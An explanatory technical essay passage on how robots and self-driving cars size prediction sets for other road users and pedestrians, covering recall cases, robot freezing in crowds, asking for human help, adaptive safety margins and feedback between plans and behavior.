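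Many benchmarks don't test for this problem. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, notes that they typically test predictions that ignore the self-driving car's own plan. They also tend to weight errors of the same size equally, even though an error about a car that is turning away may not affect the plan, while the same error about a car crossing the self-driving car's path could be catastrophic.

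*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment on how often changing a driving model's prediction changes its plan. Researchers altered three models' internal predictions of a nearby car, either moving its predicted path into the model's own way or correcting a mistaken prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64, or a little over 60% for each model. In the remaining cases the plan stayed the same, so a prediction error doesn't always make the plan worse, nor does correcting one always improve it.

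### Predicting one step at a time

Interventional predictions usually come from simulating the encounter in short steps. At each step, the robot's car makes its planned move and the model predicts everyone else's next move from what has happened so far, so later parts of the plan can't affect earlier predicted reactions. Tang and colleagues point out that some older planners already worked this way, including the 2017 driving planner by Schmerling, Leung and colleagues.

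Newer systems use the same idea, often called conditional prediction. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), a model trained to imitate human drivers controls every car in a simulated scene. The researchers then impose a path on one car and let the others react. In their demonstration, another car advances farther than in the original prediction, which lets a third car set off earlier. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts SMART, an existing step-by-step traffic model, to account for the planner's intended path without retraining.

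Tolstaya and colleagues considered step-by-step simulation but decided against it because small errors can build up over many steps, simulating every road user takes a lot of computation, and a limited number of random simulations may miss a rare response. These objections are serious for a planner that uses sets. A response that never comes up in the simulations is missing from the set, just as a reply that is never sampled is missing from a chatbot's set.

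A step-by-step model can also learn a misleading pattern when the sensors miss the cause of a driver's action. Suppose side-road drivers often pull out because the other driver has waved them on, but the recordings don't show the wave. The model will learn that when a car starts to pull out, the other driver usually yields. It will then predict that the other driver will yield to a robot that pulls out without being waved on. The Shapley test would not detect this problem, because the misleading cue is in the first two seconds of the path.

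Tang and colleagues regard passing their test as a minimum requirement. A planner can query any path, including many that no recorded driver took, and they consider it impractical to train a model that is accurate for all of them. They suggest adding a component that detects unfamiliar plans, so that the planner can't exploit a prediction with no data behind it. In the junction records, a car pulls out in front of someone who was keeping her speed in only 14 of 1,000 encounters, so a prediction about that maneuver should come with a warning.

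Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem by itself. It sizes its prediction sets using past errors, which were recorded with drivers who chose when to go. If a planner chooses differently, the sets may no longer have the guaranteed coverage.

### Expecting others to cooperate

A designer can also narrow the set by assuming that other people will help the plan succeed. A planner that counts on full cooperation reverses the worst-case rule and judges each action by its best outcome:

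$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \max_{h \in C} \; u(a,h)$$

At the junction, this planner goes even if its set includes all three responses, because the best result of going is 10, far higher than the best result of any other action.

Few engineers would write this rule on purpose, but a milder version is easy to build in. A designer may reason that the other driver doesn't want a crash either, and so will brake if the car pulls out. That is true of most drivers who see the car in time to stop, but not of a distracted driver like the one in the roundabout simulations by Tian, Sun and colleagues.

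Assuming that the other driver won't cooperate can be just as dangerous. On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the robotaxi had predicted that the other car would keep moving forward, so it slowed down and steered right. But the other driver stopped to let it pass. No one was injured.

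Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator, gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph and a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could predict with too much confidence that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. By the time the robotaxi had planned a path around the predicted movement, it could be too late to avoid a crash.

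This is the clearest recent case in which an official record names a wrong prediction of a driver's response as the cause. It doesn't show that Zoox's predictor confused conditional with interventional prediction, since a model can be overconfident for many reasons. But it does show that a designer can't make a set safe just by adding the more aggressive responses. Steering right was reasonable if the other driver proceeded but bad if the driver stopped, so the set had to include both responses. One way to handle both is contingency planning, which prepares a different continuation for each response.

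### Expecting others to follow the rules

Human drivers also leave some possible responses out of their predictions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, argue that drivers have to assume that others will follow traffic rules. A driver who took seriously everything a car in the next lane could physically do would keep swerving away from cars that were only driving past.

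Their model of a human driver therefore starts with the paths a vehicle could physically take and gives less weight to those on which its compliance with the rules gets worse. Paths on which compliance stays the same or improves all get equal weight. While a car is in its own lane, drifting out of it is an unlikely path. Once the car has crossed the line, staying across it doesn't make compliance any worse, so the model gives that path as much weight as a return to the lane, and the predicted set widens.

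Schumann and colleagues compared the model with data on human drivers in three emergencies: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car at an intersection failing to yield. The model closely reproduced when drivers reacted and which maneuvers they chose. It therefore describes human drivers well, but human drivers do crash. Like the confidence term β, the model widens its set only after something has gone wrong, so a planner that copied it would have to be able to stop or swerve in the time left.

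A predictor may rely on the rules of the road and on ordinary mechanics. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covers 444 vehicles and states that the software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle".

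According to the filing, the prediction was wrong because of the unusual towing angle, not the tow truck's choice of lane, so the error concerned how a vehicle moves more than how a person behaves. As with a wrong prediction about a person, the car had not planned for the path the pickup actually took.

Although Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later, while the pickup was still on the road behind the tow truck. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Human drivers make different mistakes, so the next driver might well have avoided the pickup. Cars that run the same software share the same prediction sets, so if one car fails to predict a response, the others probably will too.

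A new predictor can also make an old planning rule dangerous. Waymo's cars have long had features that keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then sometimes drove on because the software classified them as being in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behavior. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo changed the software to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way, so a wrong prediction about the bus now does less harm.

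### Too few kinds of driver

Even a predictor without these faults needs an assumption about how much drivers differ. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their simulation, a car has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometer. The other drivers range from timid ones, who want a two-second gap to the car ahead and give way readily, to aggressive ones, who want a one-second gap and don't consider others at all.

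A planner that treated every driver as average often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations, which the study defines as any car having to brake hard or slow to under 15 m/s. A second planner knew the full range of drivers but assumed it could learn nothing about any particular driver. It was much safer but never reached the left lane more than 80% of the time. The best planner started with the full range and narrowed it for each driver by watching how that person drove. Compared with the two simpler planners, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

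Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied the actual range of drivers from a fifth to twice what the planners assumed. The planners lost little performance when drivers varied less than assumed, but performance fell significantly when they varied more, both in absolute terms and relative to a planner that knew each driver's type. The researchers conclude that designers should assume a wider range than they believe to be true.

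The simulation makes crashes impossible, so too narrow a range of driver types leads only to hard braking, slow traffic and missed lane changes. It could do more harm on real roads. Too wide a range does little harm because these planners average over the types in it, and the best of them soon learns that most drivers are not extreme. An unlikely type has little effect on their plans, but it could completely change a worst-case planner's choice.

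## Sets that are too wide and planners that freeze

A car at the junction waits if its prediction set includes all three responses. The wait lasts a few seconds on a quiet road, but on a busy road there is always another driver who might accelerate, so the car may never pull out. Roboticists say a planner freezes when it stops or hesitates because no action is safe against every response in its set.

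Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, a 2010 paper about robots in crowds. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) also counts a moving robot as frozen if it swings back and forth between two directions without getting anywhere.

### How the gaps close

A robot with a radius of 0.35 meters must keep its center at least 0.6 meters from the center of a person with a radius of 0.25 meters to avoid touching them. If it can predict the person's position only to within *q* meters, it must keep its center at least 0.6 + *q* meters from the predicted position. It can therefore pass between two people only if their predicted positions are more than 2 × (0.6 + *q*) meters apart.

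Suppose two people walk toward the robot side by side, 3 meters apart. With exact predictions, the robot needs 1.2 meters to pass between them. With the 0.8-meter circles from the conformal example, it needs 2.8 meters and just fits. If the circles for a later moment have a radius of 1.2 meters, it needs 3.6 meters, which is too wide for the gap. The robot can still go around one pair, but not around a row of people that stretches across a corridor.

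*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise condition for when a robot freezes in front of a row of people standing still. It freezes if it is already within its minimum distance of each person and all neighbors in the row are less than twice that distance apart, because every forward movement then counts as unsafe.

A larger crowd also makes each circle bigger. Suppose the robot must be 95% sure that all ten people in a crowd stay inside their circles. The simplest correction divides the 5% miss rate by ten, so each person's circle needs 99.5% coverage. That takes at least 199 past cases, compared with 19 for 95% coverage. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve in each direction, each circle's radius grows by a third and its area by 77%. If the circles must also hold at five future moments, the robot needs 50 circles, each with 99.9% coverage.

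When people move independently, this correction makes the circles barely larger than necessary, since ten independent circles with 99.5% coverage all contain their person 95.1% of the time. The circles are much too large when the misses happen together, for example when a whole group turns toward a train that has just arrived. As with a single path, the designer can instead size the circles by the largest error in each past scene, but then everyone's circle depends on the least predictable person in the scene.

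### Why better predictions are not enough

Fan and colleagues list several attempts to narrow the circles with sharper predictions, including better models of individual walkers and frequent replanning, which lets the robot rely mostly on short-range forecasts. But Trautman and Krause argued that wide circles are not the whole problem, because the robot would freeze even with perfect predictions of individuals.

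Imagine a stream of people walking one meter apart. The robot can predict exactly where each of them is going, so *q* is zero, but it still needs 1.2 meters to get through, so it waits or makes a long detour. A human pedestrian would walk up to the stream, and the two nearest people would each shift about ten centimeters.

The robot doesn't plan on those ten centimeters because it treats other people's paths as fixed. Its forecast is correct while it stands still, since nobody has a reason to make room and everyone walks where it predicted. It needs an interventional prediction of what people will do if it moves toward them, and it has to work out its own path and theirs together. Fan and colleagues report the same conclusion, that a robot can't navigate a dense crowd well without a model of how people and robots jointly avoid each other.

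This remedy is close to the mistake Google's car made when it expected a bus to make room. Expecting a walker to shift by ten centimeters is less risky than expecting a bus to brake, but both rely on other people to cooperate, and a robot that assumes too much cooperation will collide with people.

Frozone tries to avoid freezing without assuming cooperation. The robot tracks the people in view and picks out those who are heading across its path. It predicts where they will be a short time later, draws the smallest convex shape around those positions, and turns by the smallest angle that clears it. Where possible it passes behind people, so they don't have to adjust. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods. They designed it for crowds of up to one person per square meter, and say that beyond a certain density a robot can hardly eliminate freezing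 unless people cooperate.

Fan and colleagues instead trained a robot by trial and error to learn how people in a crowd adjust to one another, without explicitly predicting what they would do. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues point out that behavior learned this way comes with few guarantees.

### Trouble before the robot stops

Complete stops are the extreme case. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) compares two earlier experiments in which Trautman took part. In one, the robot came to a standstill only at 0.55 people per square meter (1.8 square meters per person). In the other, performance was already three times worse somewhere between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter. At 0.2, each person has five square meters, which few people would call crowded.

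Sun and colleagues blame what they call pacing mismatch, a misjudgment of how willing people are to share space. They represent a person's intentions as a preferred path with a bell curve around it. The spread of the curve represents the person's flexibility, or how readily she will leave that path. Many planners estimate flexibility once and hold it constant, although people adjust it as they get close to each other.

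Their example is a robot and a pedestrian who approach a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. They compare three planners:

- The first planner predicts the pedestrian's path, then plans around it. It expects her to walk straight through without leaving any room, so the robot makes an unnecessary detour.
- The second planner works out both paths together but keeps the flexibility that it estimated in the open room. It expects her to slow down before the door and then dash through, and it plans a similar dash for the robot.
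- The third planner lets both flexibilities change at every step. It expects each party to keep to a narrower path near the door, and the two pass through together.

One mistaken assumption can therefore make a robot too cautious or too aggressive, depending on the rest of the planner. It can also make a prediction set too wide at a door even when the set is the right size in the middle of the room. The doorway example uses simulated trajectories, and Sun and colleagues call it anecdotal. It doesn't show how much of the threefold loss in the earlier experiment came from pacing mismatch.

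### When stopping is not safe

In the junction example, waiting has a payoff of zero whatever the other driver does. That is reasonable while the car is still on the side road, but if the car stops after creeping halfway into the lane, the other driver may hit it. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues likewise warn that a robot can end up in a collision if it halts or oscillates in a crowd.

A stationary car can also cause harm without being hit. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires,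 including the one at the substation.

The figure of 1,500 may count stops instead of cars. According to a filing with the CPUC, the state regulator, only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m.

*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) uses the roboticists' word "froze", but Waymo attributed the problem to a backlog of requests for human confirmation rather than to wide prediction sets. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that some waited in the road for an answer.

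Uncertainty about other drivers may have prompted some of the requests, since people behave less predictably when the lights are out. Waymo doesn't say what prompted them, but its account describes a queue, and queues can grow quickly. Suppose a support team can answer 40 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. Each car's caution seems to cause little delay when the designer considers one car at a time, but a blackout affects all the cars at once.

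The stranded cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and says they worked in smaller outages.

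Waiting can endanger the passenger too. If an attacker stands in front of a robotaxi, a planner that rules out any movement toward a person will hold the car there with the passenger inside. A designer who gives waiting a payoff of zero assumes that nothing bad can happen while the car is stationary. Once the planner accounts for the dangers of waiting, every option may have a terrible worst case, and the worst-case rule can only pick the least terrible option.

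### Asking a person instead

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also avoid freezing by asking what the person meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system that predicts a set of next steps the person might have wanted and uses the size of that set to decide when to ask.

Their example is a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles the instruction as follows:

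1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the system reads off the probability that it gives to each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

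Conformal prediction sets the cutoff using 400 past scenarios with known correct answers. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 35%. With a cutoff of 30%, both options stay and the robot asks, but at 40% only the plastic bowl stays and the robot goes ahead.

Ren and colleagues proved that the robot then completes at least the chosen share of tasks if new tasks come from the same process as the past ones and people answer correctly. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

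For tasks with several steps, the system calibrates on the step where the model gave the correct option its lowest probability. One hard step therefore lowers the cutoff for all the easy ones, and the robot asks more questions throughout. Sizing a pedestrian's circles by the largest error along her path has the same drawback.

The rule also depends only on the number of options, not on how bad a mistake would be. If the planner can't tell which of two clean plates the person wants, it asks, just as it does about the metal bowl, although only the bowl could start a fire. Ren and colleagues offer an extension for tasks with more than one acceptable answer. A worst-case planner with payoffs would go further and ask only when the worst mistake would be worse than the interruption.

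#### Fewer needless questions

A planner can ask for help less often if its language model is trained to produce smaller sets. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) did this with Gemma3-1B, a small model that moved a simulated robot around a grid. At each step the model chose among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Training penalized the model whenever its set contained the correct action and at least one other. This penalty did not apply when the set missed the correct action, so the model first had to learn to include it.

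Before training, the set always contained all six actions and the robot asked for help at every step. The table shows how often it asked after ordinary training and after training with the extra penalty.

| Coverage target | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% of steps | 1.0% | 72% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 39% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 7% |

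Most of the improvement came from making the model better at the task, which cut the help rate from 100% to 12.7% at the 95% target. The penalty reduced it further, but helped least at the highest reliability targets. With the penalty, raising the target from 95% to 96% increased the number of questions by more than a third. The sets were also wider than necessary, since even at the 85% target the robot's plans were correct in 97% of missions.

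Another approach is to work out why the robot is unsure. KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step the person picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. In that study, a robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A model that handles both images and text judges which results fit the instruction. If several fit, the robot asks a question. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over, and later learns from the correction.

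How often the robot asked depended heavily on the quality of the probabilities. When the model reasoned step by step and then stated its confidence, it treated nearly every case as ambiguous, and the robot asked close to 100% of the time. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having the model first list what the person might want and then judge each movement against each possibility. For an instruction to use the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side", for example, the model considered both left-handed and right-handed people.

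The team measured the share of each task during which a person had to help, counting a question as a single step of help. In a task with a cup, the share was 6% with the new method, 10% when a person watched the robot and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its control software disagreed. In a harder task with a block, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. The small gap between 5% and 6% doesn't include the effort of constantly watching the robot, which the new method doesn't require.

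Half of the instructions in these tests were deliberately ambiguous, and the right response to those was to ask for clarification. A robot that never asks has the lowest possible help rate, so that rate means little without the success rate. On ambiguous instructions, the robot that asked clarifying questions had a success rate 15 percentage points higher than a similar system that always guessed.

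Using set size to decide when to ask questions may be harder for AI agents that work through long tasks on a computer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. With such poor confidence scores, conformal prediction would need large sets, so the agents would ask many questions.

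All of these methods depend on someone answering. In the San Francisco blackout, the cars sent confirmation requests as designed, but there were too few people to reply.

### A safety margin that adapts

A moving robot often has no time to ask, so researchers have looked for ways to be cautious only where it matters. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, worked on the safety filter, which checks each proposed movement and changes it if necessary. Their filter uses a safety value *h*, equal to the squared distance to a person minus the square of the minimum distance, which is 1 meter. Leaving out a small allowance for the time between checks, the robot may move only in ways that satisfy

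$$\dot{h} + h \ge \lambda$$

where *ḣ* is how fast *h* is changing and λ is a safety margin for errors in predicting the person. At a distance of 2 meters, *h* is 3. With λ = 0, the robot and the person may approach each other at up to 0.75 meters per second. With λ = 1 the limit is 0.5 meters per second, and with λ = 3 the robot may not let the distance shrink at all. A margin that is too large can therefore freeze a robot that still has 2 meters of free space.

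Gonzales and colleagues used conformal risk control, which controls the average amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin, so a small excess counts for less than a large one. Ordinary conformal prediction would control only how often the error exceeds the margin. The researchers calculated suitable margins in simulation, then trained a small neural network to choose λ at each moment from the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them and the predicted safety value.

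The filter was tested in two kinds of simulation. In one, a person walked straight at the robot and randomly passed on the left or right. In the other, the robot crossed a crowd whose movements came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. The baselines were the same filter without a margin, a version with a fixed margin, and MPPI, a planner that compares many random movements and has no safety guarantee.

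| Method | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |
| MPPI | 34.4% | 77.6% | not tested | not tested |

In the head-on test, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but the robot seldom reached its goal. In the crowd, the robot collided more often and reached its goal less often with the fixed margin than with the adaptive one. Gonzales and colleagues don't explain the extra collisions. A plausible reason is that a robot with few permitted movements stays in people's way for longer.

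The adaptive margin missed its target of a roughly 99% chance of staying safe. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that picks the margin, and they expect worse results if real people behave differently from those in the training data. Even with a perfect network, the guarantee would cover only one time step. The head-on test had 80 steps. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of coming too close, 55% of runs would come too close at least once.

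### Planning first and checking afterwards

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different cause of freezing. Many planners treat prediction sets as areas that the robot must never enter. If the sets grow until they cover every route, the planning problem has no solution. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès makes this worse because it sometimes produces infinite sets, which a robot can't plan a path around.

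CoCoNav treats the sets as costs while it plans and as limits when it checks the plan:

1. It predicts each pedestrian's path 12 steps ahead and keeps a separate error radius for each step, which it adjusts as it observes how wrong its earlier predictions were.
2. It plans a path that makes progress, with a penalty for going near people. Since this is only a penalty, a path always exists.
3. It checks whether the path stays clear of every circle. If so, the robot takes the first step and plans again.
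4. If not, it runs the same check on a list of fallback movements, such as holding still, slowing down or braking in a turn.
5. If none of them passes, the robot brakes and records that no available action was certified as safe.

The last step matters because most safety filters rely on a safe fallback being available, and CoCoNav does not guarantee that one will be. Its guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to people over the long run, but the limit rises with every step at which the robot missed a pedestrian or had no certified action. Such steps are common in a packed crowd, so the guarantee could become too weak to be useful there.

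The circles also grow with the number of people. CoCoNav combines everyone's prediction errors into one figure, the square root of the sum of their squares, and uses the resulting radius for each person. If the predictions for eight people are each off by 0.3 meters, the combined error is 0.85 meters.

Guo and colleagues compared CoCoNav with three planners in a simulated 10-by-10-meter area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians. ST-Planner reacts to where people are now, MPPI is the sampling planner from the previous study, and ACP-MPC builds adaptive conformal sets into its planning. With 8 people walking toward the robot, ST-Planner collided in every trial. ACP-MPC had few collisions but took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time limit. With 8 or 12 people, CoCoNav reached the goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%.

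The trade-off was less favorable in a separate test with 8 people walking in random directions. Replacing the adaptive conformal sets with CoCoNav's method raised the success rate from 20% to 100% and cut the average time from 59 to 29 seconds, but it also raised the collision rate from 10% to 20%. If this test used ten trials per method, as the main comparison did, the difference is one collision, which is too small to show whether the faster robot was more dangerous. The rise in successes, from two to ten on the same assumption, is much harder to attribute to chance.

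The checking step itself added little time. The robot took 27 seconds without it and 29 seconds with it, and its closest distance to people rose from 0.52 to 0.56 meters on average. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but report no success or collision rates for it.

Twelve people in 100 square meters is 0.12 people per square meter. That is below the range where the earlier robot's performance fell by a factor of three, and less than a quarter of the density at which a robot came to a standstill. CoCoNav's predictor also uses pedestrians' past movements and doesn't account for the robot's plan. If Trautman and Krause are right, a dense enough crowd would still stop CoCoNav, even with well-sized circles, because its predictor doesn't predict that people will step aside for the robot.

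## When the plan changes how people respond

CoCoNav sizes its circles from its past prediction errors, and other conformal methods work similarly. Those errors were measured while people were reacting to the robot's earlier plans. If the robot begins to pass closer to them, they may swerve more, making the old circles too small.

A system's plan affects how people behave, and this feedback makes choosing the size of a prediction set a circular problem. The plan depends on the size of the set, people's behavior depends on the plan, and the right size depends on how people behave. Interventional prediction reduces the problem by trying to forecast how people will react to the new plan. But an interventional model's errors can also change with the plan, and the designer still has to make the set large enough to cover them.

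### How recalibration can go wrong

Suppose a robot plans with circles of radius *r* meters around people's predicted positions. With a larger radius, the robot leaves more room, so people swerve less. As an illustration, let the radius that would cover 90% of people be 1.2 − 0.5*r* meters.

The robot starts cautiously, with a radius of 2 meters. People hardly react, and the recorded errors show that 0.2 meters would have been enough. If the designer then reduces the radius to that, the robot passes much closer, people swerve, and covering 90% of them requires a radius of 1.1 meters. The table continues the example and compares it with a method that widens the set in advance.

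| Round | Simple recalibration: radius used | Radius needed | Widening in advance: radius used | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 m | 0.20 m | 2.00 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 | 0.20 m | 1.10 m | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| 3 | 1.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| 4 | 0.65 m | 0.88 m | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |

In rounds 2 and 4, simple recalibration sets the radius too small, so coverage falls below 90%. The swings shrink over time because changing the radius by one meter changes the errors by only half a meter. If the errors changed by more than a meter, the swings would grow.

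The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès wouldn't prevent the first misses in round 2, because it widens the set only after a miss.

### Widening the set before the plan changes

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, proposed a way to change the plan without losing coverage along the way:

1. Start with a radius large enough to be safe, and compute a plan for it.
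2. Carry out the plan many times. For each run, record the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions, and find the radius *q* that would have covered enough of the runs.
3. Work out the most that people's behavior could shift if the plan changed.
4. Add this amount to *q* to get the next radius.
5. Compute a new plan for that radius, and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses a level slightly above the coverage target to allow for limited data. With 1,000 runs and a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction would take the 901st smallest error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues take the 939th, to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

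The bound in step 3 is the feedback gain κ. It is how far a person's path can move per unit change in the robot's controls, multiplied by how much the controls change per meter of change in the radius. If κ is 0.5, changing the radius by one meter shifts a person's path by at most half a meter.

Step 4 has a small circle of its own, because the new radius *r*<sub>*j*+1</sub> has to cover the shift that it will itself cause:

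$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

If κ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies this is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j \end{cases}$$

The first line applies when the current radius is larger than necessary, and the second when it is too small. In the example above, κ is 0.5 and the first update gives (0.2 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 0.8 meters. The rule reaches the right radius in one step because the people in the example react exactly as strongly as the bound allows. If they reacted less, the new radius would be larger than necessary and shrink over several rounds.

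Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved that, if the bound on people's reactions is correct, each round's new radius has the target coverage, with the chosen confidence, before the robot has tried the new plan. If some plan is safe against every response in the set, that plan is then safe with at least the same probability.

### Quadcopters and a pedestrian

One test of the method simulated a quadcopter flying among five others. The starting radius was 8 meters, and the gain was 0.6. In the first round, a radius of about 1.31 meters would have covered the recorded errors. The next radius was therefore

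$$\frac{1.31 + 0.6 \times 8}{1.6} \approx 3.82 \text{ meters}$$

The new radius is 4.18 meters smaller than the old one, so the other quadcopters could shift by up to 0.6 × 4.18, or about 2.51 meters. Adding the measured 1.31 meters gives 3.82 meters again.

By the fifth update, the radius had shrunk to about 1.02 meters. This is below 1.31, so the measured errors must have fallen as the plan changed. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter's score for progress toward its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

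No method in this test, including simple recalibration, had any collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that all the quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in the same training environment, so the other quadcopters barely reacted to changes in the plan. The test shows that the method can shrink an overcautious radius, but it gives little evidence of how the method performs under strong feedback.

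Feedback was much stronger in the other test, which simulated a car driving past a pedestrian. With simple recalibration, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius stabilized. Two methods that measured errors only once used a radius of about 0.54 meters, and their coverage stayed near zero. With widening, coverage stayed at the 90% target while the radius settled near 0.78 meters.

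These coverage failures were not necessarily collisions, because the simulated pedestrian often left the prediction set by getting out of the car's way. She walks at 0.5 meters per second, and the simulation also pushes her away from the car. The push grows as the car gets closer, from 0.2 meters per second at a distance of 2 meters to 0.5 meters per second at 1 meter. The predictor omits this push by design.

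The car's cost function measures its final distance from its destination and its control effort. The safety condition requires a gap of at least 0.8 meters. Neither includes the pedestrian's detour, so although the method isn't designed to force her off her path, nothing in it discourages this. A forced detour doesn't raise the car's cost, and the plan is still certified as safe as long as the gap holds. The drop in cost that the study reports over the rounds therefore reflects improvements only for the car.

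### What the guarantee depends on

People's reactions have to change smoothly with the plan. This is reasonable for a pedestrian who gives a car slightly more room when it comes slightly closer. But the driver at the junction either yields or continues, and a few more centimeters of creeping could switch her from one to the other. At such a point, a tiny change in the plan causes a large change in behavior, so no moderate value of κ is correct. The robot's own plan can also jump, for example from passing a person on the left to passing on the right.

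The bound can also be too large to use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from how much a small difference in the robot's controls could grow at each time step. If differences could grow by 10% per step, they would be 117 times larger after 50 steps, the length of the pedestrian simulation. The researchers therefore suggest estimating the bound in practice by trying several radii and measuring the steepest change in behavior between any two. This makes the method usable, but the estimate could miss a reaction that doesn't show up at the tested radii.

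The 95% confidence applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the 5% risks could add up to 100%, so a designer who wants every round to be safe needs a stricter setting and more data.

The proof that the radius converges requires a gain below 1/3, but the quadcopter study used 0.6. The stricter limit comes from the second line of the formula, which can overshoot when the radius has to grow. The distance from the final radius can then be multiplied by as much as 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 3 at a gain of 0.6. When the radius is shrinking, the factor is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75. The quadcopter's radius started far too large, which may be why it came down without trouble. A gain above 1/3 doesn't rule out convergence, and the invented example also converges with a gain of 0.5. The safety proof for each round doesn't require convergence.

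### Retraining until behavior settles

Feedback also affects systems that don't move. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict, a field that began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. In one of its examples, a navigation app recommends a side road to people leaving a concert, and so many of them take it that it is no longer the fastest route. A bank's forecast can instead help cause the defaults it predicts, if the bank charges risky applicants more interest and some of them can't afford the higher payments.

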